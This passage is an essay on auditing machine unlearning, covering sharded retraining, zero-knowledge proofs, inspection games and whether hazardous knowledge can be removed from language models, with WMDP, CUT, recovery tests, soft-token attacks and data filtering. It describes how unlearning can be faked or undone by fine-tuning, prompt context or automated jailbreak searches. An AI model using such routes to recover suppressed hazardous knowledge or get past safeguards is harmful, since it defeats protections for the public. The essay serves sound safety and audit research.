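The audit takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain the whole system, but it can take more than the deletion did. To delete the data, the provider restarts from the checkpoint at the end of stage 7 and does 27 of the 55 units of work in the full series of stages. An auditor who doesn't want to take that checkpoint on trust has to start from random weights and do all 55, about twice as much.

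Repeating the training of shard 13 also can't show that the photograph was only in that shard. If the provider also put a copy in shard 4, an auditor who repeats one other shard at random has a 1 in 19 chance of picking it. Repeating all 20 would settle the question, but then SISA saves the auditor no computation. Someone therefore needs to check which data goes into which shard when the provider first trains the system and has nothing to hide yet.

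SISA's exact guarantee fails if people use knowledge of the shards to decide what to delete, so the provider has to commit to the shard assignment and the seeds without publishing them.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

In a cryptographic commitment, the provider publishes a short string calculated from its data and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the data from the string, but the provider can't later claim that the string stood for different data. When it needs to, the provider can show an auditor the data and the random number, and the auditor can check that they produce the published string.

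A cryptographic commitment fixes data without revealing it, and a zero-knowledge proof lets the provider also prove something about that data while keeping it hidden. For example, the provider could commit to its dataset, a list of deleted records and its new model, then prove that the model is the result of running a certain training program on the dataset without the deleted records. The verifier learns only that this is true.

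To produce such a proof, the provider writes the training program as a long series of additions and multiplications, called an arithmetic circuit. For example, (a + b) × c has one of each. The proof shows that all the operations are consistent with the sealed inputs and outputs. A provider that did a different calculation has almost no chance of producing a proof the verifier accepts.

Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, who include two of SISA's designers, applied this to unlearning in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022). *zkUnlearner*, which proposes a rival design, describes their method as follows. The provider keeps one list of hashes for training data and another for deleted data. A hash is a short string that acts as a record's fingerprint. To delete a record, the provider moves its hash to the second list, retrains on the remaining data, and proves that it did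 both.

According to *zkUnlearner*, this method works only when every update uses the whole dataset, which rules out ordinary minibatch training. It also reveals how many records people have deleted, and the provider has to rebuild the circuit after every deletion.

*zkUnlearner* keeps the dataset and the circuit the same and adds a sealed list of bits, one for each record. The training program multiplies each record's contribution to the gradient by its bit:

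average gradient = (b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + … + b_N g_N)/(b₁ + b₂ + … + b_N)

Here g₁ is the gradient for record 1, and b₁ is 1 if the provider may use that record and 0 if it must leave it out. To delete a record, the provider changes its bit to 0 and retrains. Each new list of bits is combined with the previous one so that a 0 can never become a 1. If the old bits are 1, 1, 0, 1 and the provider submits 1, 0, 1, 1, the result is 1, 0, 0, 1, so the third record stays deleted even though the provider submitted a 1 for it.

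The models in the experiments were tiny. The neural network had four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, with about 40 weights in total. Proving a single training step on 50 examples took 0.94 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Checking the 192-byte proof took 0.2 seconds. Set-up took another 8.9 seconds, but the provider doesn't have to repeat it for later deletions.

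Proving time grows in proportion to the number of training steps. With SISA, the provider only has to prove the retraining of the affected shard, but retraining on 30,000 examples in minibatches of 50 still takes 600 steps per epoch. At 0.94 seconds per step, proving one epoch would take more than nine minutes, and proving 100 epochs would take nearly 16 hours. LeNet, the small digit classifier in the forging experiments, has about 1,500 times as many weights as the model used for this timing. If proving time also grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving 100 epochs for LeNet would take almost three years.

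This is only a rough guide, because other proof systems may be faster and the provider could spread the work over many machines. But these experiments are no evidence that anyone can prove a large language model was retrained.

Trusted hardware offers similar evidence with much less computation. It is a processor with a sealed area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor signs a statement of which program ran there and on which data. The program runs more or less normally, so there is no enormous proof to calculate. However, the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has found a way into the sealed area. *zkUnlearner* mentions an earlier unlearning system of this kind and objects that it doesn't prevent forging.

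### Where the data came from

The objection applies to proofs as well as to hardware. Thudi and colleagues warned when they proposed verifiable computation that a provider can run a genuine calculation on forged minibatches.

*zkUnlearner* therefore doesn't let the provider choose its minibatches. The provider must draw them using a verifiable random function, which turns a secret key and an agreed input into a random-looking number and a proof that the number is right for that key. This greatly reduces the number of minibatches a forger can try, though the paper leaves open how likely the forger still is to find a close match.

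Random minibatches don't remove duplicates, such as Ben's photograph, which is identical to Ana's. *zkUnlearner* also treats duplicates as a forging risk. It requires the provider to prove, for each example in a minibatch, whether its gradient is suspiciously close to the deleted example's gradient. The check would flag Ben's photograph, but it isn't clear what should happen next. Ben still consents, and under the Toronto definition nobody has done anything wrong. *zkUnlearner* concedes that deleting such lookalikes could infringe other people's rights and would let malicious users force the removal of legitimate data.

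A more serious problem is that the provider can misrepresent the dataset before committing to it, because a commitment only shows that the dataset hasn't changed since then. Suppose the provider had listed a second copy of Ana's photograph under another name, with one pixel altered. The copy would have a completely different hash, so the provider could prove that it removed Ana's record and retrained correctly while the copy remained in the training data.

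An auditor therefore needs some control over the origin of the data as well as a proof of the computation. In *zkUnlearner*, each person who supplies data checks and signs the commitment to the bits for their own records. That could work for hospitals that pool patient records, since each hospital knows what it contributed. It won't work for text that a company collected from the web, because the people who wrote it never signed anything and may not know that the company has it. Even the hospitals' signatures wouldn't rule out a lookalike record that the provider added itself.

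### Fines and inspections

Audits also influence how thoroughly a provider chooses to unlearn data. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game. The provider chooses ε, where a larger ε means weaker unlearning. A regulator chooses m, the number of inspections, without telling the provider. If the provider fails any inspection, it pays a fine and has to unlearn the data to a required standard.

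Stricter unlearning makes the model perform worse. In their model, the loss of performance is Gη²/ε, where η is the share of the data that people want deleted and G depends on the model. Weaker unlearning is easier to detect:

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−mε)

If the fine is p and each inspection costs c, the regulator does best with (1/ε) × ln(pε/c) inspections, or none at all if ε is below c/p. Here are the results for a fine 100 times the cost of an inspection:

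| Provider's ε | Best number of inspections | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.027 | about 37 | 63 percent |
| 0.1 | about 23 | 90 percent |
| 0.5 | about 8 | 98 percent |
| 1 | about 5 | 99 percent |

When unlearning is nearly perfect, inspecting isn't worth the money. When it is poor, a few inspections are enough.

The paper also finds that a regulator can sometimes inspect less often when people request more deletions. With more requests, honest unlearning lowers the model's performance more, so the provider unlearns less thoroughly and becomes easier to catch. Lin and colleagues say this is consistent with a recent fall in audits in China, though that fall could have many other causes.

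I put little weight on the result, because the detection formula assumes that the regulator has the best test mathematically possible. Audits by Sarmasarkar and colleagues suggest that real tests are much weaker. Those audits found nothing even at a claimed ε of 100,000, where detection is practically certain after one inspection according to the formula. With realistic tests, poor unlearning might go unnoticed, in which case cutting inspections would be a mistake.

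The model also assumes that inspections are independent, although Lin and colleagues acknowledge that repeated tests of the same trained model will often make the same mistakes. It penalizes any detectable difference from retraining, so a provider that exactly met a required standard of ε = 0.5 would still fail 98 percent of the time with eight inspections.

Two other conclusions seem more robust. Raising fines or adding inspections helps less and less, because each further improvement in unlearning reduces performance more than the last. Announcing the number of inspections in advance also helps. If inspections are secret, the regulator can't influence the provider's choice and can only weigh fines against costs. An announced plan gives the provider a reason to unlearn properly, and in the model both sides end up better off. The regulator can announce how many tests it will run without revealing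 which retained examples it will use for comparison.

SISA also changes the provider's incentives. Lin and colleagues leave exact unlearning out of their model because they consider full retraining infeasible for large systems. Where SISA is practical, an honest deletion requires less retraining, and much of the accuracy loss occurs when the provider first splits the data, so ignoring a deletion request doesn't recover it.

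### What regulators can order

Regulators have good reason not to rely on a provider's word. Lin and colleagues cite the photo-storage company Everalbum and the face-recognition company Clearview AI, both of which kept personal data after people asked them to delete it.

European regulators haven't adopted the Toronto definition. The EDPB's 2024 opinion treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data from it, or obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant, taking into account any means reasonably likely to be used. This standard concerns what people can get out of the model, so attacks on the model are relevant evidence, even those that can't prove unlearning. A provider could meet the standard without unlearning anything if the model never retained personal data. Retraining perfectly without Ana's record could also still produce a model that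 reveals her phone number, because the number appears in someone else's record too.

Tests of a finished model can't establish whether its provider obeyed an order to erase part of the training data. A regulator would need evidence of how the model was produced, such as a repeated training run or a proof tied to data whose origin the regulator can check. Few providers will have that evidence unless they planned for it before training.

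If the available evidence isn't enough, a regulator may prefer to order the deletion of whole models. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2021 settlement with Everalbum required the company to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photographs, and the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. Under such an order, nobody has to work out how much influence a particular record still has, but the regulator does have to make sure that the company has deleted every copy of the models and hasn't already used them to train others.

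## What follows for claims that hazardous knowledge was removed

A regulator that orders a provider to erase someone's data can specify which data to erase. Specifying what to remove so that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon is much harder. Unlearning has nevertheless become a popular proposal for preventing this. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) cites the interim scientific report for the AI Seoul Summit, which said unlearning could help remove capabilities that would aid people in making bioweapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

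A provider that says it has removed hazardous knowledge may be making either of two claims:

- These documents did not shape the model.
- This model cannot help someone do X.

The first claim is about how the provider trained the model, so the forging argument applies to it. Neither the weights nor a training log proves that the provider left the documents out, so checking the claim requires evidence about the training procedure.

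The second claim is about what someone could get the model to do, including someone who tries hard. One successful attempt refutes it. Failed attempts support it, but only against attempts of a similar kind and effort, so no number of them can prove it. Forging doesn't affect this claim, because if a model gives someone working help with a weapon, the claim is false even though other data could have produced the same weights.

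Good evidence that training data was deleted can be irrelevant to whether hazardous knowledge was removed. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out that membership inference tests whether a text was in the training data, which isn't what someone worried about misuse needs to know.

### Two hard cases

Even if a provider can prove that it left out every paper on making viruses spread more easily, and nothing else in the training data repeats what the papers say, the model may be able to work out much of it from ordinary virology and genetics. In that case, the claim that the hazardous knowledge was removed is false, even though the papers were left out.

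Bogen and colleagues give a similar but harmless example. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures included people's own photographs of the character. A language model would have to infer the contents of a missing paper, which is harder than drawing a character that appears in the training data. But the better a model is at scientific reasoning, the more it can infer, so leaving out the same documents may achieve less with each new generation of models.

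Now suppose a provider did train on the papers and then applied an approximate unlearning method. The model does no better than guessing on questions about the papers, but after a little further training on text that doesn't contain the answers, it gets most of the questions right. Both claims are false, though someone who only questioned the model before the further training would have believed the second.

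### Deleting the right documents

Exact unlearning requires a list of the records to delete, and there is no obvious way to draw one up for hazardous knowledge. Bogen and colleagues accept that some information, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, is dangerous enough on its own to remove. But they argue that most of the danger comes from combinations of material that is innocent or has important legitimate uses. Someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, for example, but few people would want a model that didn't know any.

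*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) draws a related distinction between unlearning for privacy, which removes a given subset of the training data, and unlearning for "content regulation", which is supposed to remove whatever would let the model produce forbidden content, regardless of which data the model learned it from. Ilia Shumailov and his co-author Nicolas Papernot had also worked on the forging argument.

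They illustrate the problem with animals. Suppose a model understands a tiger as a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra as an animal that is big, striped and gallops. The developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger, but has to keep "big" and "striped" because the model needs them for zebras. A user can then explain in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. If M is the original model and M′ the unlearned one, then roughly

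M′(explanation + question) ≈ M(question)

The researchers call this "ununlearning". It works even after exact unlearning, because a model never trained on text about tigers would also be able to use the explanation. They conclude that a developer who wants to keep a model from producing forbidden content has to filter its inputs and outputs, regardless of any changes to its weights.

*UnUnlearning* reports no experiment, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea on language models whose training data they had filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They used a language model to write questions about 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

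People disagree about how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a model can find the dangerous text with a search tool, its user could probably have found it too, so the model adds little. Bogen and colleagues describe a model that explains the difficult parts of a recipe to a user who already has it but can't follow it. Removing knowledge from the weights helps most when the facts are hard to find. It helps much less if they are in published papers and the user lacks the skill to apply them.

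Even with an agreed list, SISA would help little. Suppose a provider has trained 20 constituent models and then decides to remove 5,000 flagged documents. (Researchers commonly use a collection of 24,453 biology papers for such experiments.) If the flagged documents are scattered at random, each shard has about 250. By the batch formula, the chance that a given shard has none is (19/20)^5000, or less than one in 10^111, so the provider has to retrain every constituent. Slicing doesn't help either. With 50 slices per shard, the first slice is free of flagged documents less than 1 percent of the time, so nearly every constituent has to start again from random weights.

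A provider that can identify the suspect documents before training can usually just leave them out. Putting them all in one shard or a separate module makes sense mainly if the provider wants to keep the knowledge for approved users, such as virologists, and withhold it from everyone else.

### The WMDP benchmark

Because retraining takes so much computation, most research on hazardous knowledge has tried to suppress it in a finished model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gave this research a common test. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. Publishing questions about the most dangerous facts would itself have been dangerous, so the questions cover related knowledge, such as the background someone would need to learn first.

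Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method called CUT. It works on activations, the numbers that a layer of the network computes from a piece of text:

1. Give the model two prompts, one saying that it is a novice at a hazardous topic and one saying that it is an expert. Subtract the activations for the second from those for the first. The result, h, is a direction that stands for not knowing the topic.
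2. On hazardous text, train the model so that its activations move from their old values to the old values plus c × h, where c sets the size of the shift.
3. On ordinary text, train it to keep its old activations.

The loss adds up the two squared distances, with a weight α on the second:

loss = ‖new activations − (old activations + c × h)‖² on hazardous text + α × ‖new activations − old activations‖² on ordinary text

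They tried it on two open models, with these results in percent correct:

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 percent. CUT brought both models close to that with little loss of general knowledge. It was less precise than it appears from the last column alone, because scores also fell sharply on introductory virology and computer security, which Li and colleagues had wanted the models to retain. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

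Li and colleagues also checked whether CUT had only hidden the knowledge. Simple classifiers used to read the right answers from the unlearned model's activations did barely better than chance. An automated search found prompts that got around the original Yi-34B's safeguards in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps. They concluded that CUT did more than mask the information, though the search used only one question from biosecurity and one from cybersecurity.

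There were already reasons to doubt that the knowledge had been removed. The loss rewards unusual activations on hazardous text and doesn't compare the model with one that never learned the subject. Li and colleagues also found that updating three layers was enough, so whatever the other layers had learned was still there.

The low scores are a little suspicious. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biosecurity questions right. A model ignorant of biology could have used this shortcut on some questions, but Zephyr-7B scored only 29.3 after CUT. It also produced gibberish, whereas a model that had never studied virology would probably give wrong answers in fluent English. Together, these results suggest that CUT disrupted the model's handling of the whole subject, which isn't the same as removing facts.

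Researchers still use the benchmark in much the same way. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) measures forgetting of hazardous material by accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. It reports lower scores for its method than for RMU, an older method that also disturbs activations. But when two methods both score near 25 percent, the one with the lower score hasn't necessarily removed more knowledge.

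### Testing whether facts remain in the weights

Deeb and Roger set out to separate removed knowledge from hidden knowledge. Their definition uses a question such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. Imagine that it had been 1949 and that all the training text had said so. If unlearning really removes the fact, the resulting weights should be statistically the same in both worlds. Formally, if Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method, the mutual information between U(θ) and Y must be zero:

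I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The definition makes sense only for facts that nobody could guess, so it leaves out anything a model can work out from ordinary science.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large network, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a test:

1. Collect facts that are independent of one another, so that learning some doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
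2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Train the unlearned model further on four fifths of the facts.
4. Ask it about the remaining fifth.

The further training includes no information about the last fifth, so if the model now gets those questions right, the answers must already have been in its weights. The training only led the model to produce them.

The main experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three unlearning methods: RMU, raising the loss on the facts while lowering it on other text, and training on wrong answers. Three of the datasets covered things the model had learned in pretraining. They consisted of questions about the years of twentieth-century events, questions from a general knowledge test, and a reduced version of WMDP. To make the WMDP questions independent of one another, Deeb and Roger used an aggressive automatic filter, which kept only 785 of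 the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity. They say that most of the questions it removed could have stayed.

Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as the unlearned model's accuracy on the last fifth divided by the original model's accuracy after the same further training. The rate was at least 88 percent for every method on all three datasets when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on what it was supposed to keep by no more than 5 percent. They also recovered most of the accuracy lost by an unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released.

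The recovery rate makes the unlearning look slightly worse than it was, because random guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scores 65 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent means a score of about 57 percent. After subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from both scores, the model recovers about 80 percent of the original knowledge.

Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on the questions it was meant to keep fell to 25 percent. After further training, its accuracy on the supposedly forgotten dates was still high. The need to protect the model's other abilities therefore does not fully explain why the methods failed.

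### The birthdays correction

The fourth dataset gave a different result after Deeb and Roger corrected an error. It paired randomly generated names with random birth years. No model could have known these pairings, so the researchers first taught them to the model by fine-tuning. In an early version of the paper, the test recovered the birth years after unlearning, as it had recovered everything else. A reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and the researchers found that a few names appeared more than once with different birth years.

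Without the duplicates, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35 percent for the other two methods, which is close to what complete removal would give. A model that had never been trained on the birthdays scored at most 31.2 percent after the same further training, so complete removal would give a recovery rate of about 31 percent if the original model had learned almost all of them.

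The correction makes the other results more convincing because it shows that the test doesn't always find hidden knowledge. It also gives us a model for which the first claim is false and something like the second is true, because the birthdays shaped the model but the test found little trace of them after unlearning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, experiments that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them will overestimate how well a method would remove something learned in pretraining. The result comes from only one dataset, and Deeb and Roger leave the question to later work.

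A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some doesn't uncover the others. To gauge this risk, Deeb and Roger built a model that hid particular birthdays while still giving others. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays rose from 35 percent before the test to 83 percent after it. This is reassuring, but a better way of hiding facts might still defeat the test.

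The test also works only for facts. The ability to write software or plan an experiment doesn't divide into independent items, so nobody can teach the model four fifths of it and test the model on the rest. Much of what would make a model useful to someone building a weapon may consist of such abilities.

Li and colleagues mainly had in mind models that people use over the internet, without access to the weights. An outsider can't usually retrain such a model at will, so a high recovery rate matters less there than for a model anyone can download. It still matters, because talking to a model can be enough to get hazardous information out of it. Deeb and Roger cite work in which people did this with a model unlearned with RMU, although the model had resisted many automated attacks.

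### When the auditor supplies the answer

A test of unlearning can also be too powerful. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. An auditor with access to the weights can skip the token and adjust the numbers directly until the model produces a chosen text. Researchers call the adjusted list a soft token. Several used soft tokens to extract supposedly unlearned text and took this as a sign that unlearning had failed.

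Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried this with a control in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They counted how many soft tokens it took to make Llama 2 produce the right answers about the invented writers in the TOFU dataset. The average was 2.95 for a model trained on TOFU, between 3.06 and 3.40 across seven unlearning methods, and 3.07 for a model never trained on TOFU. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the test couldn't distinguish a model that had unlearned the TOFU data from one that still retained it or one that had never been trained on it.

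They then asked for strings of random characters, which were certainly not in any training data. One soft token was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten produced more than 400.

A rough count shows how this is possible. Each of the string's 150 characters is one of 94 possible characters, so the string contains about 980 bits. Llama 2 represents a single token with 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each come to about 65,000 bits. By adjusting these numbers until the model produces the desired text, the auditor can in effect write the text into the input.

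Chen and colleagues warn against using such results to declare unlearning methods ineffective, but the results don't show that the methods work either. Many of the same methods fail when someone rephrases the question.

Deeb and Roger's test avoids this problem because the auditor never gives the model the answers to the questions it is scored on. When the auditor can't withhold those answers, the test needs a control like the one Chen and colleagues used, a model that never had the knowledge. If the control produces the same text just as easily, the test hasn't shown that the audited model kept the knowledge.

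### Keeping the knowledge out of the weights

If knowledge from pretraining is so hard to remove, a developer can try data filtering, which means removing selected material before training begins. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford did this with language models of 6.9 billion weights, training each one from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

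Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms that a language model had extracted from the 24,453 biology papers. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. In the second stage, the researchers use a small classifier, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, to select which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

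A stricter version skips the classifier and removes everything the word list catches. In the final stage of training, which used specially selected data, this removed 9.36 percent of documents, compared with 4.96 percent when the classifier was used. The classifier would have classified nearly half of the documents the stricter filter removed as harmless. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they still saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

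Many WMDP questions can be guessed from the answer options alone, so Deep Ignorance dropped every question that three other language models could answer that way, which left 868. It also used a set of 1,076 questions in which each answer is scored separately, so that the model can't compare the options. On that set, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance.

The study compared filtering with circuit breaking, which, like CUT, trains a finished model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. The two worked about equally well when people only asked the models questions, but filtering held up better under further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles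 soon undid circuit breaking but did not teach the filtered models the hazardous knowledge they lacked.

This result is hard to achieve because the further training used the kind of papers that contain the answers. That training only has to restore knowledge a model still has, but a filtered model has to learn it for the first time. Comparing how quickly the two improve gives auditors the baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing from earlier tests, which measured how fast an unlearned model relearned something but not how fast a model that had never known it would have learned it.

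But the further training that tested this resistance used less than 0.06 percent as much text as the original training, and each run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Someone with more time and data could presumably teach a filtered model what it had missed. O'Brien and colleagues also deliberately stopped scaling up the models once the unfiltered version got half of WMDP's biology questions right, so the experiment can't show how much a far more capable model would infer from the text the filter left in.

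Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt, as the questions about abstracts showed. Circuit breaking did help with this, and combining it with filtering protected better than either alone. But all the safeguards failed when testers combined further training with text in the prompt.

A developer that already has a trained model can also use distillation. The developer suppresses the hazardous knowledge in that model, then trains a new one from random weights to imitate its outputs. Knowledge that the old model has but no longer expresses shouldn't easily pass to the new one, because the developer doesn't copy any weights. O'Brien and colleagues mention a small-scale demonstration of distillation with filtered data by Lee and colleagues in 2025. The demonstration covered models of up to 500 million weights and at most 500 steps of further training, so there is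 much less evidence for distillation than for filtering.

Distillation can support the second claim without supporting the first. The new model learns from a model that trained on the hazardous documents, so those documents have still influenced the new model indirectly, and it doesn't meet the Toronto definition. This may not matter for a weapons risk, but it does matter to someone who has withdrawn consent to the use of their data.

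*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) uses a method called selective gradient masking to try to confine hazardous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove. The developer reserves some of the weights for an unwanted subject. When training reaches a document labelled with that subject, the method blocks updates to all the other weights. Modular language models such as FlexOlmo keep whole datasets apart in a similar way, but selective gradient masking works inside a single network.

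The experiment used gradient masking to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The researchers compared this with two ways of filtering the training data. One filter left out only the biology articles, and a stricter one also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. They measured how badly each model predicted biology text and how well it predicted everything else. At any given level of performance on the other text, gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It also did better than filtering when some of the labels were wrong.

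A model trained on the biology articles with masking can end up with less knowledge of biology than one trained with those articles filtered out. A plausible explanation is that biology appears throughout an encyclopedia and no filter catches all of it. After filtering, the ordinary weights learn from the biology that remains. Under masking, the reserved weights already handle biology, so they may absorb much of what the labels missed before the developer removes them.

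That would be an advantage for hazardous knowledge, where labels are bound to be imperfect. But a model that predicts encyclopedia text badly may still be able to help with a weapon. And since the developer trains on the unwanted documents, it can't claim that they never affected the model. At most, it can claim that they affected only the part it removed, and it would have to prove that separately.

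### What developers have claimed

Developers' public statements have mostly been more cautious than the term "unlearning" suggests. O'Brien and colleagues quote several from 2025. Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. In these statements, both companies assume the knowledge may be present and rely on safeguards around the model, without claiming that the knowledge is gone.

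That approach is reasonable for a company that keeps the weights to itself, since it can monitor how people use the model and block dangerous requests. It doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. Claims about what is in the weights matter most for these open models.

Some leading developers have also said that they filter hazardous material out of their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that none of these developers had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, how they did it, or how they checked that the filter had worked. Outsiders can't evaluate either claim from such statements, which don't identify the supposedly missing documents or describe what anyone tried to get out of the model afterwards.

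### What a checkable claim would state

To support the first claim, a provider would need to keep a record of the data and describe the filter, including its rules, the share of documents it removed, and its error rate on a sample that experts had labelled independently. If the training data originally contained 100,000 hazardous documents, a filter that caught 99 percent of them would leave 1,000, and a reader should be able to work that out from what the provider reports. The provider may have good reason not to publish the full list of filter terms, since it could serve as a guide to dangerous topics. In that case, the provider could show the list to a trusted auditor and publish a cryptographic commitment to the list and the filtered dataset.

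The developer would then need evidence that it trained the model on the filtered dataset and nothing else. Existing zero-knowledge proofs of training only work for models far smaller than large language models. For now, the most a developer could realistically offer is a training log, with commitments made before training, that lets an auditor repeat randomly chosen steps. This evidence has to cover all training up to release, because fine-tuning on a few thousand documents could restore the knowledge that filtering removed.

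For the second claim, the provider would report what testers tried, whether they had the weights, how much computation and text they used, how many attempts they made, and their best result as well as the average. The provider would also report the results of the same tests on a similar model without the filter, to show that the tests can detect the knowledge when it is there, and if possible on a model known to lack it. Training a second frontier model for comparison would be extremely expensive, so the comparison might have to use smaller models with the same filter.

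The number of attempts matters because even if 20 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level (0.86^20 is about 0.05). That limit applies only to attempts like the ones the testers made. *Deep Ignorance* reports most of the information needed to evaluate a claim that hazardous knowledge was removed, including the filter, the amount of further training, the comparison models and the attacks that succeeded, though its results for further training are averages of only four runs.

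A claim much narrower than "we removed the hazardous knowledge", but one that others could check, might read: "We removed these categories of documents from the data before training. Testers with full access to the weights, using up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, could not raise the model's score on these questions above that of a model that had never been trained on the subject." The provider would need to update this claim whenever it fine-tuned the model or connected it to a search engine, since either could supply the missing information.
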